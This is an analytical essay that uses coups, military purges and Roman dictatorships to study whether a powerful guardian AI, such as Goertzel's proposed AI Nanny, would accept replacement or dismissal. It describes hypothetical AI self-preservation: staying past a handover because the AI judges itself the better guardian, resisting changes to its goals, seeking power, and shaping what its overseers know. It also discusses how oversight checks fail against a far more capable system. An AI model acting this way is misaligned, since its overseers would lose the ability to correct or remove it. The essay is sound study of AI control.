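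Mahmud kept his throne but had to give up the new army. He had ordered Mustafa IV killed, which left him the only male member of the dynasty and the rebels with nobody to put in his place. Sunar (2022), in *Chasing Janissary Ghosts*, reports that the Janissaries then pressed him to father a son and were open about wanting someone who could replace him.

### Eighteen years of preparation

For the next eighteen years Mahmud strengthened other forces and weakened the Janissary corps from within. He reformed the two artillery corps and paid them better. By 1826 they had 14,400 men on their rolls, though the real number was probably lower, and a separate field artillery unit had another 1,000. In a secret order he asked for the names of Janissaries who were good with weapons, so that he could win them over. An Ottoman official recalled some thirty years later that Mahmud could not control Janissary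 promotions, which went by seniority, but could discharge people, so he removed the best officers, befriended them, and left the stupid ones in command. Ağa Hüseyin Pasha, a former Janissary commander, became his most important ally against the corps.

Mahmud also tried to deprive the Janissaries of their usual supporters. He gave food and money to the poor, spread propaganda against the corps and kept spies in the coffeehouses. In November 1825 he appointed a new head of the ulema whom he expected to cooperate. He had meanwhile subdued most of the provincial magnates.

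Şimşek warns that historians, knowing how the story ended, can make Mahmud's actions look more deliberate than they were, and that no document proves he was following a plan from the start. As late as 1821, Mahmud proposed European drill for the whole army, withdrew the proposal when the Janissaries objected, and had to admit two of their middle-ranking officers to his council.

In late May 1826 Mahmud announced a new unit, the Eşkinci. Each of the 51 Janissary companies in the capital was to supply 150 musketeers, for a total of 8,109 men including officers. Officials presented the unit as a reform of the corps and called its drill Egyptian, and so Muslim, rather than European. They also collected 209 signatures on a written agreement, about 140 of them from Janissary officers. Mahmud would get a trained force if the corps complied, and if it rebelled, it would be breaking its own agreement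 at a time when he was ready to fight.

The drills began on 12 June, and the Janissaries rebelled on the night of the 14th. The next morning the ulema issued a fatwa against them, and Mahmud had the Prophet's banner carried to the Sultan Ahmed Mosque as a rallying point. According to one chronicler, more than 10,000 men attacked the barracks. By another estimate, about 3,500 of the attackers were theological students. Şimşek thinks at most about 3,000 Janissaries opposed them, because many were away in the provinces or at war in Greece. Hüseyin's cannon broke down the gate and his men set the barracks on fire. The Janissaries' last stand lasted no more than an hour, according to Sunar, and the speed of the victory surprised even the sultan.

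### What had changed since 1807

| | 1807 | 1808 | 1826 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New force | 25,000 on the rolls; idle in the capital | Revived army; fought for the sultan | 8,109 planned; three days into training |
| Artillery | Joined the revolt | Joined the revolt | Fought for the sultan |
| Ulema | Their head backed the revolt | Lower ranks joined the revolt | Issued a fatwa for the sultan |
| Result | Sultan deposed, new army abolished | Sultan survived, new army abolished | Corps destroyed |

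The new unit of 1826 was the weakest of the three and contributed almost nothing to the victory. Its recruits came from the Janissary companies, so Mahmud could hardly have relied on them against the corps. He won with artillery troops, whom the Janissaries had known for years, had fought beside in 1808, and had less reason to see as their successors. He used one force to defeat the Janissaries and another to take over their work later, and he had the first ready before he announced the second.

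A replacement also has to be independent of the incumbent. Selim's army was more independent of the Janissaries than the Eşkinci were, but it did not save him, because he never used it and the other armed corps, the clergy and much of the city opposed him. In 1826 the artillery refused the Janissaries' appeal for help, and the religious scholars who might have legalised their revolt had already sided with the sultan.

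Secrecy also helped Mahmud. He kept some of his orders out of circulation even within his own bureaucracy, and a French observer reported that 50,000 muskets from Liège had been hidden in the palace. A guardian superintelligence would probably be much harder to deceive than the Janissaries were, and people training a successor model to take over its work might have to do so in its view.

### The killing and the weak years

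Nobody knows how many people died. The historian Howard Reed, whom Şimşek cites, estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 Janissaries died in the barracks. The British ambassador, Stratford Canning, reported about 6,000 executions on top of those deaths and later raised his figure for the dead to 8,000. Among Ottoman historians, Esad Efendi gave 1,000 dead and Ahmed Cevdet 5,000, while other Ottoman informants spoke of 700 or 800. Esad was the court chronicler and had a motive to keep the number low, yet even his figure amounts to about one in seventy of the city's adult Muslim men. The government also exiled some 20,000 people from the capital.

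Accounts differ on whether the Janissaries could have saved themselves by surrendering. One later informant said that Mahmud left them a line of retreat and spared anyone who denied being a Janissary. An acquaintance of Hüseyin, who heard the story from him, said that the attackers closed every exit and gave no quarter. Surrender was certainly dangerous in the weeks that followed. Officials promised to keep honouring the pay tickets, then persecuted the people who came to collect, and secret execution orders followed some of the officers into exile. Mahmud could break such promises because, unlike a principal that still had to meet the compliance condition, he no longer needed the Janissaries' consent.

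The new army, the Asakir-i Mansure, paraded its first regiment of 1,527 men on 20 June, before they had uniforms. Less than two years later Russia invaded. Şimşek judges that the new troops were too few and too poorly trained for a major war, and the war of 1828–29 ended disastrously for the empire. Other setbacks also contributed to the defeat. The Greek revolt had drained the treasury, and a British, French and Russian fleet had destroyed the navy at Navarino in 1827. The Janissaries might not have done better, since so few of them went on campaign, although they had fought hard against the Russians as recently as 1811. Still, Mahmud had dismissed them before the new army was ready to defend the empire, and it won few victories during the rest of his reign.

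### Who could dismiss the new army?

Mahmud soon began to fear his new soldiers. To fill the ranks quickly, his government had let former Janissaries enlist. Within months it suspected some of them of planning to murder Hüseyin, who commanded the new army. It sent their battalion to the Dardanelles, where officials scattered the men among several warships. In October 1826 it arrested 29 people, eight of them soldiers of the new army, for plotting to revive the Janissary corps. The grand vizier then split up another regiment and shipped it to the Aegean islands and the Dardanelles. Sunar doubts that either plot was serious. The second seems to have started with a soldier who complained about beatings and a pipe-seller who predicted that the Janissaries would return, and the suspects confessed under brutal interrogation.

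The government could break up these units because they were small and new, and because other troops would carry out its orders. A ruler who keeps several separate forces can use some against another, as Mahmud had used the artillery against the Janissaries. That protection fails if the forces unite or if one outgrows the rest. Mehmed Ali, the governor of Egypt, had lent Mahmud his disciplined regiments to fight the Greeks, and the Eşkinci's chief instructor came from Mehmed Ali's army. In 1831 Mehmed Ali went to war with the sultan, who could not dismiss him either.

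Destroying the corps removed the main check on Mahmud's power. Şimşek finds that after 1826 no person or institution could restrain him, short of rebellion, foreign war or a lack of money and soldiers. His successors were less secure. According to Istanbul Tarihi's *The Last Century of Ottoman Istanbul*, military coups dethroned four more sultans after Selim, the last of them Mehmed VI. At least three fell after the Janissaries were gone.

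## Niger's guard commander acts before he can be dismissed, 2023

On 26 July 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum, who had not yet dismissed him. According to Reuters' *Behind Niger's coup, a feud over the former president's legacy* (2023), the coup followed months of acrimony between the two men. Reuters drew on 15 interviews with Nigerien security officials and politicians and with current and former Western officials. Most interviewees are unnamed, and Reuters could not reach Bazoum or Tchiani.

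### The guard and the president

Tchiani had led the guard since 2011. According to ADF's *Niger coup underscores dangers of presidential guards* (2023), the guard put down an attempted coup by other soldiers in March 2021, two days before Bazoum's inauguration. Bazoum kept Tchiani in his post. By 2023 the guard had only about 700 members, but it was the best-equipped force in the capital, Niamey, and the president lived inside its base.

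Bazoum wanted to escape the influence of his predecessor and patron, Mahamadou Issoufou, and was removing senior people from the army and the administration. In April 2023 he removed General Salifou Mody as armed forces chief, and in June he named him ambassador to the United Arab Emirates. He also reduced the size of the guard and began to examine its budget. Tchiani heard talk of his own removal, according to Africa Confidential. It quotes a source as saying that the government was due to discuss the matter on 27 July, the day after the coup. The date depends on that single unnamed source, but the cuts to the guard had already given Tchiani reason to worry.

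Tchiani may have had several motives. He said he acted because the government was failing to keep the country safe. Many people in Niamey suspected the involvement of Issoufou, who stayed silent in public for several days. Someone close to Issoufou told Reuters that he had been trying to mediate, and pointed out that the junta had arrested Issoufou's son, the oil minister. Tchiani prepared carefully, sounding out a few other commanders and waiting until large numbers of troops had left for Independence Day celebrations in Diffa, a 20-hour drive from the capital.

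### The siege that ended without a fight

On the morning of 26 July Bazoum was about to leave for his office when he noticed that the guard had surrounded his house. He went to a safe room and waited several hours for a rescue. Around noon the presidency announced that the army and the National Guard, a separate force, would attack if the mutineers did not stand down. Several hundred of Bazoum's supporters marched towards the palace, and National Guard troops took up positions around the compound.

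Tchiani had meanwhile asked Mody to win over the other forces. At about nine in the evening, a little-known colonel announced on state television that Bazoum was no longer president. Nine officers from almost every branch of the security forces stood beside him. The National Guard's second-in-command was also there, although his own troops were still besieging the mutineers. The next day the army command endorsed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly confrontation between different forces, and the National Guard ended its siege. Tchiani did not appear on television until 28 July, after the other commanders had publicly supported him.

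Bazoum had the authority to remove Tchiani and probably had enough soldiers to do it, but their commanders would not fight. In the model from the first section, only forces willing to fight count towards the ruler's defences. Suppose the guard has strength 1 and the other forces in the capital have strength 10. If all the other forces fight the guard, the coup succeeds with probability 1/11, or about 9 percent. The probability rises to one half if their commanders risk only a tenth of their strength, and to 1 if the commanders keep their troops in barracks.

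Each commander had reasons to hold back. An attack on the compound would have endangered the president and his family, and a commander who attacked alone would probably have lost. Crisis Group also notes that in the coups of 1999 and 2010, one branch of Niger's military seized power and the others then joined it, "ostensibly" to avoid clashes between comrades. Officers in 2023 could therefore expect one another to do the same. MacArthur's subordinates had taken for granted that his dismissal ended his command, but Niger's officers had learned from experience that a president under arrest no longer governs.

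Another danger of dismissing people one at a time is that someone already dismissed can join those who still hold their posts. Bazoum had taken away Mody's command and named him an ambassador, but Mody never left for the post and became Tchiani's deputy in the junta. Imprisoning him would probably have prevented this. Imprisonment carries a greater risk of resistance, but it was the most common way of purging elites in the 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020 that Political Violence at a Glance examines.

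### Why an agent might move first

The compliance condition describes an agent who has already been ordered to leave. Tchiani had to decide before that, while he still commanded the guard. An extension of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the prospect of dismissal alone can cause a coup.

Suppose that the general's post is worth 0.7 to him and life after dismissal 0.2. While he commands the guard, a coup would succeed with probability 0.6 and cost him 0.1, so it is worth 0.5. Once he has lost the guard, a coup would succeed with probability 0.1 and be worth nothing, so he would accept the dismissal. If he thinks that the president will dismiss him with probability s, waiting is worth

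0.7(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.7 − 0.5s.

This is less than 0.5 when s is above 0.4. He therefore stages a coup if he thinks the chance of dismissal is above 40 percent, even though he would have obeyed a surprise dismissal order. He acts on this belief whether or not the president really plans to dismiss him.

Gradual pressure can make matters worse. If the president's budget cuts reduce the value of the general's post to 0.6 before they weaken the guard, the general launches a coup once s exceeds 0.25. A good retirement offer would help. If the general trusted the offer and life after dismissal were worth 0.5, waiting would be at least as good as a coup for any s.

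The other option is to dismiss the commander by surprise, but this requires secrecy and a successor whom the troops will obey. Sharif kept his plan secret in Pakistan in 1999 but lacked such a successor. In Niger, Tchiani's guard surrounded Bazoum every day, so the president could hardly have planned to replace Tchiani without some risk that he would hear of it.

### Sanctions and the years after the coup

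On 30 July the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) gave the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum and said it might otherwise use force. Its members also closed their borders with Niger, suspended commercial and financial transactions and froze the state's assets in the region's central banks. The same day, Crisis Group reports, thousands of people in Niamey demonstrated in support of the junta. ECOWAS never invaded, and in February 2024 it lifted most of the sanctions.

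The threat came too late to deter Tchiani from seizing power. Backing down would then have meant returning the presidency to the man he had locked up, who would have had good reason to put him on trial. The economic sanctions mostly hurt the country and did little to change his choice. Only an invasion could have removed him by force, and that would have required other governments to accept a war that Niger's own army had refused to fight.

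Tchiani was sworn in as president in March 2025 for a five-year transition. In August 2026 he faced a mutiny, described in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026). Soldiers angry about jihadist attacks, and apparently also about their food and equipment, took comrades hostage at the air base in Niamey. They outnumbered the presidential guard sent to retake it. The mutiny collapsed after the Africa Corps, a Russian force with only 200 to 300 personnel in the country, intervened on the ground and from the air. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a New York think tank, told Asadu that "it is easier to go full-blown on repression when it's a foreign force".

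In 2023 France and the United States together had more than 2,000 troops in Niger, but they did not fight for Bazoum. A much smaller foreign force helped Tchiani keep power because it was willing to shoot. The drawback for Tchiani is that he now depends partly on soldiers who answer to Moscow.

Less than two weeks after the mutiny, Tchiani replaced the armed forces chief, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, a key member of the junta who had held the post since the coup. Tchiani gave no reason, according to Associated Press' *Niger’s junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026). Africa Intelligence's *Dismissed former chief of staff General Barmou put under surveillance* (2026) reports that Barmou is under house arrest, although he is not thought to have instigated the mutiny. There is no report that anyone fought to keep him in the post.

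Bazoum was still a prisoner in September 2026. At a United Nations human rights review in Geneva that month, Niger's government rejected calls from France and Canada to release him. A newspaper editorial carried in PlaneteAfrique's *Le piège Bazoum* (2026) describes him as a man the junta can neither try nor free.

### When dictators purge

Bazoum tried to weaken a commander who was at the height of his power. As described earlier, most rulers seem to avoid this. Sudduth's data show how strongly the decision to purge depends on the risk of a coup.

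Each of her roughly 3,200 observations covers one leader in one year, and 320 of them include a political purge of officers. Nobody can observe how likely a coup was in a given year, so she uses two indirect measures. The first is whether the ruler has just taken power by coup, which discourages other officers from plotting. Her coefficients imply that in the first year, such a ruler's odds of being overthrown by a coup are about a third of other rulers' odds, while the odds of purging officers are about three times as high. By the fifth year, the odds of a purge are about 1.6 times as high.

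Sudduth leaves out purges of officers who fought against the ruler during his coup, because new military rulers might have more enemies to punish. When she also leaves out officers linked to the previous government, the odds of a purge in the first year are still about 2.4 times as high. Rulers who came to power in other ways are least likely to purge at the start, which is hard to explain if new leaders in general tend to purge.

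For the second measure, she estimates each ruler's yearly risk of a coup from facts such as the country's wealth, its military budget and whether it has a ruling party. She then compares the risk with that country's usual level. When the risk is one percentage point lower, the odds of a purge are about 8 or 11 percent higher, depending on the model version. Sudduth (2017), in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, combined several indicators of officers' willingness and ability to stage a coup and again found that rulers do less to weaken the army when the risk is high.

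Barmou's dismissal is consistent with this. A failed coup reveals which units support the ruler and can leave his opponents weaker for a while. In Sudduth's data, rulers who survived a failed coup have about twice the odds of purging. Bazoum's case can only illustrate the argument, because he was an elected president and her sample consists of dictatorships.

Purges are routine in her larger dataset, introduced in *Purging Militaries*, which covers 566 leaders and 1,007 purges, ranging from dismissals and forced resignations to executions. In most regions, about one in four dictatorships removed someone from their military or security forces in any given year; in Latin America, it was closer to one in five. Most leaders never carried out a violent purge. But if a commander seizes power before the ruler can remove him, as Tchiani did, there is no purge of that commander to record. This is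 another reason a long list of purges makes dismissal look safer than it is.

### Do purges cause coups?

Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied 134 coups in 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004 and found that purges raise the risk of a coup. They argue that when a ruler jails or kills his associates, others close to him begin to fear for themselves and may see a coup as their last defence.

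The estimated effect is modest. One more purge would raise a country's yearly risk of a coup from 4 percent, roughly the average in the data, to about 5 percent. In most versions of the analysis, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, so chance alone could fairly easily produce it. By comparison, the risk was almost seven times as high in autocracies without an elected legislature as in those with one. Bove and Rivera think legislatures give powerful people a way to bargain with the ruler instead of overthrowing him.

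The order of events is also a problem, because a new ruler may jail his predecessor's allies in the same year as his coup, in which case the coup caused the purge. Bove and Rivera checked for this by looking at purges in earlier years. Purges one year before had no significant effect, while those two and three years before had a small effect, again significant at the 10 percent level.

The two findings are consistent, because rulers can choose to purge when the risk of a coup is low and a purge can still raise the risk above what it would otherwise have been at that moment. The invented figures below cover 2,000 years of rule, half with a weak army and half with a strong one.

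| | Weak army | Strong army | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge | 9 coups in 300 years (3%) | 8 coups in 20 years (40%) | 17 in 320 (5.3%) |
| No purge | 7 coups in 700 years (1%) | 98 coups in 980 years (10%) | 105 in 1,680 (6.3%) |

A purge triples the risk of a coup when the army is weak and quadruples it when the army is strong. But rulers who purge suffer slightly fewer coups overall, because they nearly always choose years when the army is weak. Researchers therefore have to compare armies of similar strength to find the true effect of a purge. Bove and Rivera account for the army's size and spending, past coups and public unrest, but temporary weakness is harder to measure. If they missed some of it, purging a strong army is more dangerous than they estimate.

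The two lines of research still differ on the longer run. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) reports that purges within the past three years make a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13 percent less likely, while Bove and Rivera found a slightly higher risk over a similar period. This may be partly because Bove and Rivera count only jailings and executions, including those of opponents outside the regime, whereas Sudduth's data also include officers who only lost their posts. Quietly retiring a general may frighten other officers less than executing him.

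### China's generals in 2026

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking officer, for unspecified violations of law and political discipline. He was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to Sudduth, President Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on the commission since 2022, along with dozens of other senior officers. Xi had promoted many of these men himself.

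Sudduth's article describes no attempt by the officers or their allies to retaliate. She argues that a lack of retaliation strengthens a leader further, because the remaining officers conclude that nobody can resist him and become less willing to try. A purged general also loses access to the meetings where he could coordinate with his peers, and he can no longer reward subordinates, who now have reason to avoid him. Each of Xi's purges may therefore have made the next one safer, although the leadership's secrecy makes it hard to know how close anyone came to resisting.

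Sudduth thinks rulers in Xi's position should not leave even a seemingly loyal general in a key post for long. Zhang had been regarded as a close ally of Xi. Tchiani had commanded Niger's guard for twelve years under two presidents when Bazoum began to reduce it. Bazoum would have been safer replacing him before relying on him for protection.

Removing generals early deprives an army of their experience, even if they don't resist. Zhang and General Liu Zhenli, whom Xi purged with him, were among the few Chinese commanders with combat experience, and Sudduth expects that training younger officers to replace it will take several years. A ruler can wait for a better time to remove generals, because an army's ability to stage a coup rises and falls. But if a guardian AI only grew stronger, the safest time for its principal to dismiss it would be at the beginning, before anyone had seen how it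 behaved with real power.

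## The AI Nanny: a guardian with a fixed term

A principal can try to avoid having to dismiss a strong agent by setting its departure date before it starts work. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed this for a guardian AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. The system would police the world for up to 200 years and then hand control to a more intelligent AI. He chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

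Goertzel worried about the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people would transform the world. He thought that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that it would let small groups do more and more damage, and that governments reacted too slowly to prevent this. Nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably treat people well. He thought a mildly superhuman one would be much easier to build, and that it could keep people safe while they worked on the harder problem. He called the idea odious, but he also thought government was odious and still necessary.

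Goertzel's Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is mild only compared with what might come later. He would connect it to surveillance systems worldwide and a massive force of robots. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, its competence θ and its resources m would both be enormous, so no government could expect to remove it by force.

### Goals that pull against each other

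Goertzel would program the Nanny with explicit goals, and it would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Six of the goals affect whether and how it would leave:

- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals
- to avoid changing its programmed goals
- to avoid raising its own intelligence quickly
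- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it may have misread its goals

The AI Nanny would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. The design provides for its replacement, but nobody has the power to dismiss it for a fault or to punish it.

A more intelligent AI could threaten the Nanny's control more than any other technology. The Nanny can avoid an outright contradiction by treating its successor as an exception, since handing over control is one of its goals. But it would have to decide which research projects might produce the right successor and which a dangerous rival, probably long before anyone had finished either. If it blocked everything that looked dangerous, the 200 years would end without a successor. The goal also requires only that the successor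 be more intelligent, not that it be good for people. To check that, the Nanny would have to judge a mind more capable than its own, and people would have the same difficulty judging the Nanny.

What the Nanny does on the last day depends on how much weight its designers gave to the handover. Suppose its other goals are worth 10 to it, and it is sure to achieve them if it stays. It thinks the successor would achieve them with probability h, and it values the handover itself at w. Leaving is then worth 10h + w and staying is worth 10, so it leaves when

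w ≥ 10(1 − h).

A weight of 1 is enough if the Nanny is 90 percent confident in its successor, but the weight has to be 5 if it is only 50 percent confident. This is the compliance condition with the weight w in place of v, the value of obeying for its own sake. Before the deadline, the Nanny has even less reason to step down, because it can satisfy the mandate just as well by waiting.

The Nanny's resistance to changing its goals would help people in one respect, because it would hold on to the goal of leaving as firmly as to the rest. The danger is that it would also hold on to a goal that the designers got wrong. Suppose people concluded after fifty years that a 200-year term was far too long. The Nanny would resist shortening it, and its openness to suggestions about misreading its goals would not help, because the number is in its instructions and it would have read it correctly. If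 it had misread a goal, people could tell it so, but the Nanny would decide which of them were thoughtful and whether they were right. Goertzel admits that it might also misread the goal of being open to suggestions, and then interpret all the others closed-mindedly.

The closest thing people have to a power to dismiss the Nanny is its inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose. If the inhibition covers everything the Nanny does, a strong majority could suspend the Nanny by opposing it. But the Nanny itself would estimate what people would think if they knew what it was doing, and it could influence much of what they did know. An inhibition is also weaker than a prohibition, so an agent that weighs its goals might override it when enough was at stake. After two centuries without disease or scarcity, a strong majority could even oppose a handover to an unknown machine, and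 the inhibition would then conflict with the Nanny's mandate to leave.

### Goertzel's replies

Some critics expect the Nanny to become a dictator. Goertzel replies that the tendency to be corrupted by power is part of human psychology, not a feature of intelligent systems in general, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. He may well be right, but the Nanny in the example above stays because it thinks it is the better guardian, not because it wants power. General Tchiani gave a similar reason for his coup, and whatever his real motives were, an AI could give that reason sincerely.

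Critics also point to Steve Omohundro's *Basic AI Drives*, which argues that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that the argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to an AI competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have. But even without rivals, more power would help the Nanny with most of its goals. An AI trying to abolish disease, for example, can do more with more laboratories. Goertzel's condition for the drives to matter would also be met at the handover, when the Nanny would face a successor required to be more intelligent than itself.

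Another worry is that the developers might secretly build in an override that made the Nanny obey only them. Goertzel replies that they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. An open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk further. But humanity would need an override to dismiss the Nanny, and Goertzel gives that power to nobody, to protect people from whoever might hold it. He answers only "Oops" when an imagined critic asks what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny had started, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

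He says people should get a feel for the Nanny before giving it too much power. This is probably his best safeguard, because they could still switch off a weak system that behaved badly. But as with a weak general, they could infer little about v from good behaviour at that stage.

Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years, perhaps with a better condition for handing over. He does not explain who would decide this, or how they would stop the Nanny long enough to change its instructions. The Nanny would also have some control over whether the problems got solved, because it could block the research. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel allows for a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever.

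The proposal depends on the Nanny being much easier to build than a benevolent superintelligence. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the same problems. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's system would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for a simpler one. The objection seems strong for the handover, because the Nanny has to keep its goals for two centuries, interpret them correctly and accept replacement by something it cannot fully judge. Goertzel also assumed an AI with explicitly written goals, and conceded that the job might be harder if the designers understood their system poorly. Today's leading models learn their behaviour in training, so they are closer to the harder case.

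### The Roman dictators

For three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators who held exceptional power for a short time and then gave it up. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC and finds that none of the dictators seized control of the state. In an emergency, one of the two consuls, the annually elected heads of government, named a dictator for a particular task, usually a war. Some dictators only held an election or performed a religious rite. A dictator served until he finished the task or six months had passed, whichever came first.

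The most famous of them is Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. According to Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), he defeated the enemy, led a triumphal procession through Rome, and resigned on the sixteenth day of a six-month term. He would have resigned sooner, but he stayed for the trial of Marcus Volscius, whose testimony had helped drive Cincinnatus's son into exile. Fear of the dictator kept other officials from obstructing the trial, so even in Livy's flattering account, Cincinnatus used his power for a family matter before giving it up. Livy wrote more than four centuries later, so the details are uncertain.

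Devereaux thinks early resignation was good politics. A dictator could gain little in his remaining months, but if he solved the crisis and went home, he earned a reputation that would help him for the rest of his career. Staying on was also hopeless. The other magistrates remained in office and could stop cooperating. He did not control the tribunes, who protected the common people, and he could not make laws alone. His soldiers were citizens who would have had to help abolish their own voting assemblies, and he did not command them long enough to win their personal loyalty. In the compliance condition, p was close to 0 and d was high.

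Lucius Manlius tested these limits in 363 BC. He became dictator to drive a ritual nail into a temple wall, but began raising troops for a war instead. He had to resign before he could begin the campaign, and faced prosecution the next year.

The six-month limit on Roman dictators may have mattered less than is often thought. According to *Dictator* (2022), a review of the historian Mark Wilson's book of that name, the limit probably fell out of use because the first dictators set an example by resigning as soon as their job was done. Some later dictators stayed longer than six months, but only one of the 66 in Wilson's evidence tried to remain beyond his mandate. If Wilson is right, the Romans relied less on a date than on people around the dictator who could see for themselves that the war was over.

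### Sulla leaves and Caesar stays

By the first century BC, Roman generals were commanding the same armies for years. In 88 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla's political enemies took away his command, and he responded by marching his army on Rome. He captured the city again in 82, after a civil war, and had an assembly make him dictator while his men were killing thousands of his opponents. Nobody had held the office for 120 years, and Devereaux considers Sulla's version a new office with an old name. Sulla could make laws by himself, the tribunes could not block him, and his term had no time limit.

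Appian reports in *Civil Wars* that Sulla was to rule until Rome, Italy and the whole government stood on a firm foundation. Like the early dictators, he had a task to finish. But his task had no end that everyone could see, such as the defeat of an army, and only he could decide when the government was firm enough.

Then, in 79 BC, Sulla resigned. Appian finds this almost incredible, because nobody was forcing Sulla to resign and he had made many enemies. Appian explains that it was safe because Sulla had given land and money to 120,000 veterans and freed 10,000 slaves, who took his family name. These men expected to escape punishment for what they had done only as long as Sulla was safe. He dismissed his bodyguard, walked to the forum with a few friends and later moved to the country, where he hunted and fished. Appian thinks Sulla was tired of power and had come to love rural life.

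Sulla is the best evidence from Rome that an agent can leave power when nobody can remove him. He valued life after office almost as much as ruling, so he met the compliance condition even with p close to 1. But he met it because of his own tastes and because he kept enough armed supporters to deter anyone from putting him on trial. A guardian AI that kept similar power after retiring could still return.

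Appian tells of a boy who followed Sulla home, insulting him. Sulla remarked that the boy would stop any later holder of such power from giving it up. Julius Caesar, who became dictator in 49 BC, never gave up the office. According to Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, he said that Sulla did not know his ABC when he resigned. Caesar had his own dictatorship renewed and then, in early 44, made perpetual. Wilson thinks this may have meant only that he would keep it for as long as he saw fit, and so might eventually have resigned. A group of senators killed him within about two months. Mark Antony, who had been Caesar's deputy, then carried a law that made accepting the office punishable by death.

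### Who enforces the last day?

Devereaux concludes that "it is the guardrails, not the office, that matter." A deadline cannot remove anyone by itself, but it means everyone knows when an agent's orders stop being valid, so they can all refuse at the same moment without first agreeing that he has done something wrong. Niger's commanders had no such deadline, and each waited to see what the others would do. But people must still be able to refuse. To stay in power after his term ended, a Roman dictator needed soldiers and magistrates to obey him, whereas the Nanny would need only its own robots.

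The length of the term makes this worse. Six months was too short for a Roman dictator to win an army's personal loyalty, but Caesar did it in eight years in Gaul. The Nanny's term would be 25 times as long. By the end, nobody alive would remember running the world without it, unless people lived far longer than they do now. An independent successor might be able to enforce the handover, but it would have to become strong enough while the Nanny was still in charge and under instructions to prevent threats to its control.

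### An authority that people must renew

An AI guardian could also serve a series of short terms, each of which ends unless people extend it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026), the director of an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, analyses such an arrangement without proposing that anyone build it. Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a defined role in government. A constitution limits it to a domain such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking compliance with treaties. Lower levels of government keep all other powers. Human institutions may restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and it can continue only if they periodically reauthorise it. Rost assumes that it at least tries to carry out its mandate.

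Under the reauthorisation clause, a divided parliament that might never agree to dismiss an AI would also fail to renew its mandate, so the mandate would lapse without anyone having to prove a fault. The clause fails if the agent controls the people who vote on it, as Caesar's renewals show. It may also fail if they depend too heavily on the agent to refuse. If an AI is people's only protection against the next engineered pandemic, they will probably renew its mandate whether or not they trust it.

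Rost expects this dependence to grow. Legislatures will give a successful AI more tasks, it will exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and the boundaries between policy areas are too vague to limit it. Each expansion of its role would make the next renewal harder to refuse.

People would also struggle to judge whether the AI deserved renewal. They would have to compare the results with what would have happened without it, but the AI would have changed the world they were observing. It could also predict which measures they would use and influence those measures. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results. A guardian against rare disasters would be a poor fit, because a decade without a catastrophe might mean that it had worked well or that there had been no danger.

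### Why central banks are easier to control

Elected governments already give power to experts they only partly understand. Central banks make monetary policy with little political interference, because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term even if that raises inflation. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost divides their accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. A central bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify before the legislature, and politicians appoint their successors.

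One of these checks can fail while the others still work. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the bank's governor. Their own economists can help them see whether inflation is on target, and they can replace the governor if it is not.

Rost argues that the checks would fail together under what he calls radical capability asymmetry, when an AI far exceeds its overseers in every relevant respect. The overseers could not follow the AI's records or judge its answers, and it might be able to evade any sanction. He argues that all three failures occur because the overseers can no longer evaluate the AI independently.

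Suppose each of the three checks misses a serious fault 30 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. If they always fail together, all three miss it 30 percent of the time, about eleven times as often. Adding a fourth check that depends on the same understanding would not help in that case.

Rost's argument is less convincing for sanctions. A legislature does not have to understand a machine to cut off its power, and he himself calls sanctions the most tractable of the three. In Feaver's model, x is the chance that people detect a fault and y is the chance that they punish it. Being hard to understand lowers x for an AI, and being able to resist people lowers y. Both are likely to fall together as an AI becomes more capable, but its makers could still affect them separately. People could dismiss a weak AI they do not understand on mere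 suspicion. Rost also says that replacing an institution's personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person, yet his specification allows humans to replace the AI with something else.

### Four routes to accepting removal

Rost considers four ways a superintelligent authority might come to accept correction and shutdown. One is that it values the constraint for its own sake. He replies that this only restates the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the values its makers intend. It amounts to assuming a large v, and nobody knows how to ensure that in a system this strong.

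An AI might also accept removal because its design makes escape impossible, however clever it is. Researchers are working on such designs, but Rost finds that no one has shown that one works at the relevant level of capability. The designers would have to foresee every way out that a system far more intelligent than they are might discover.

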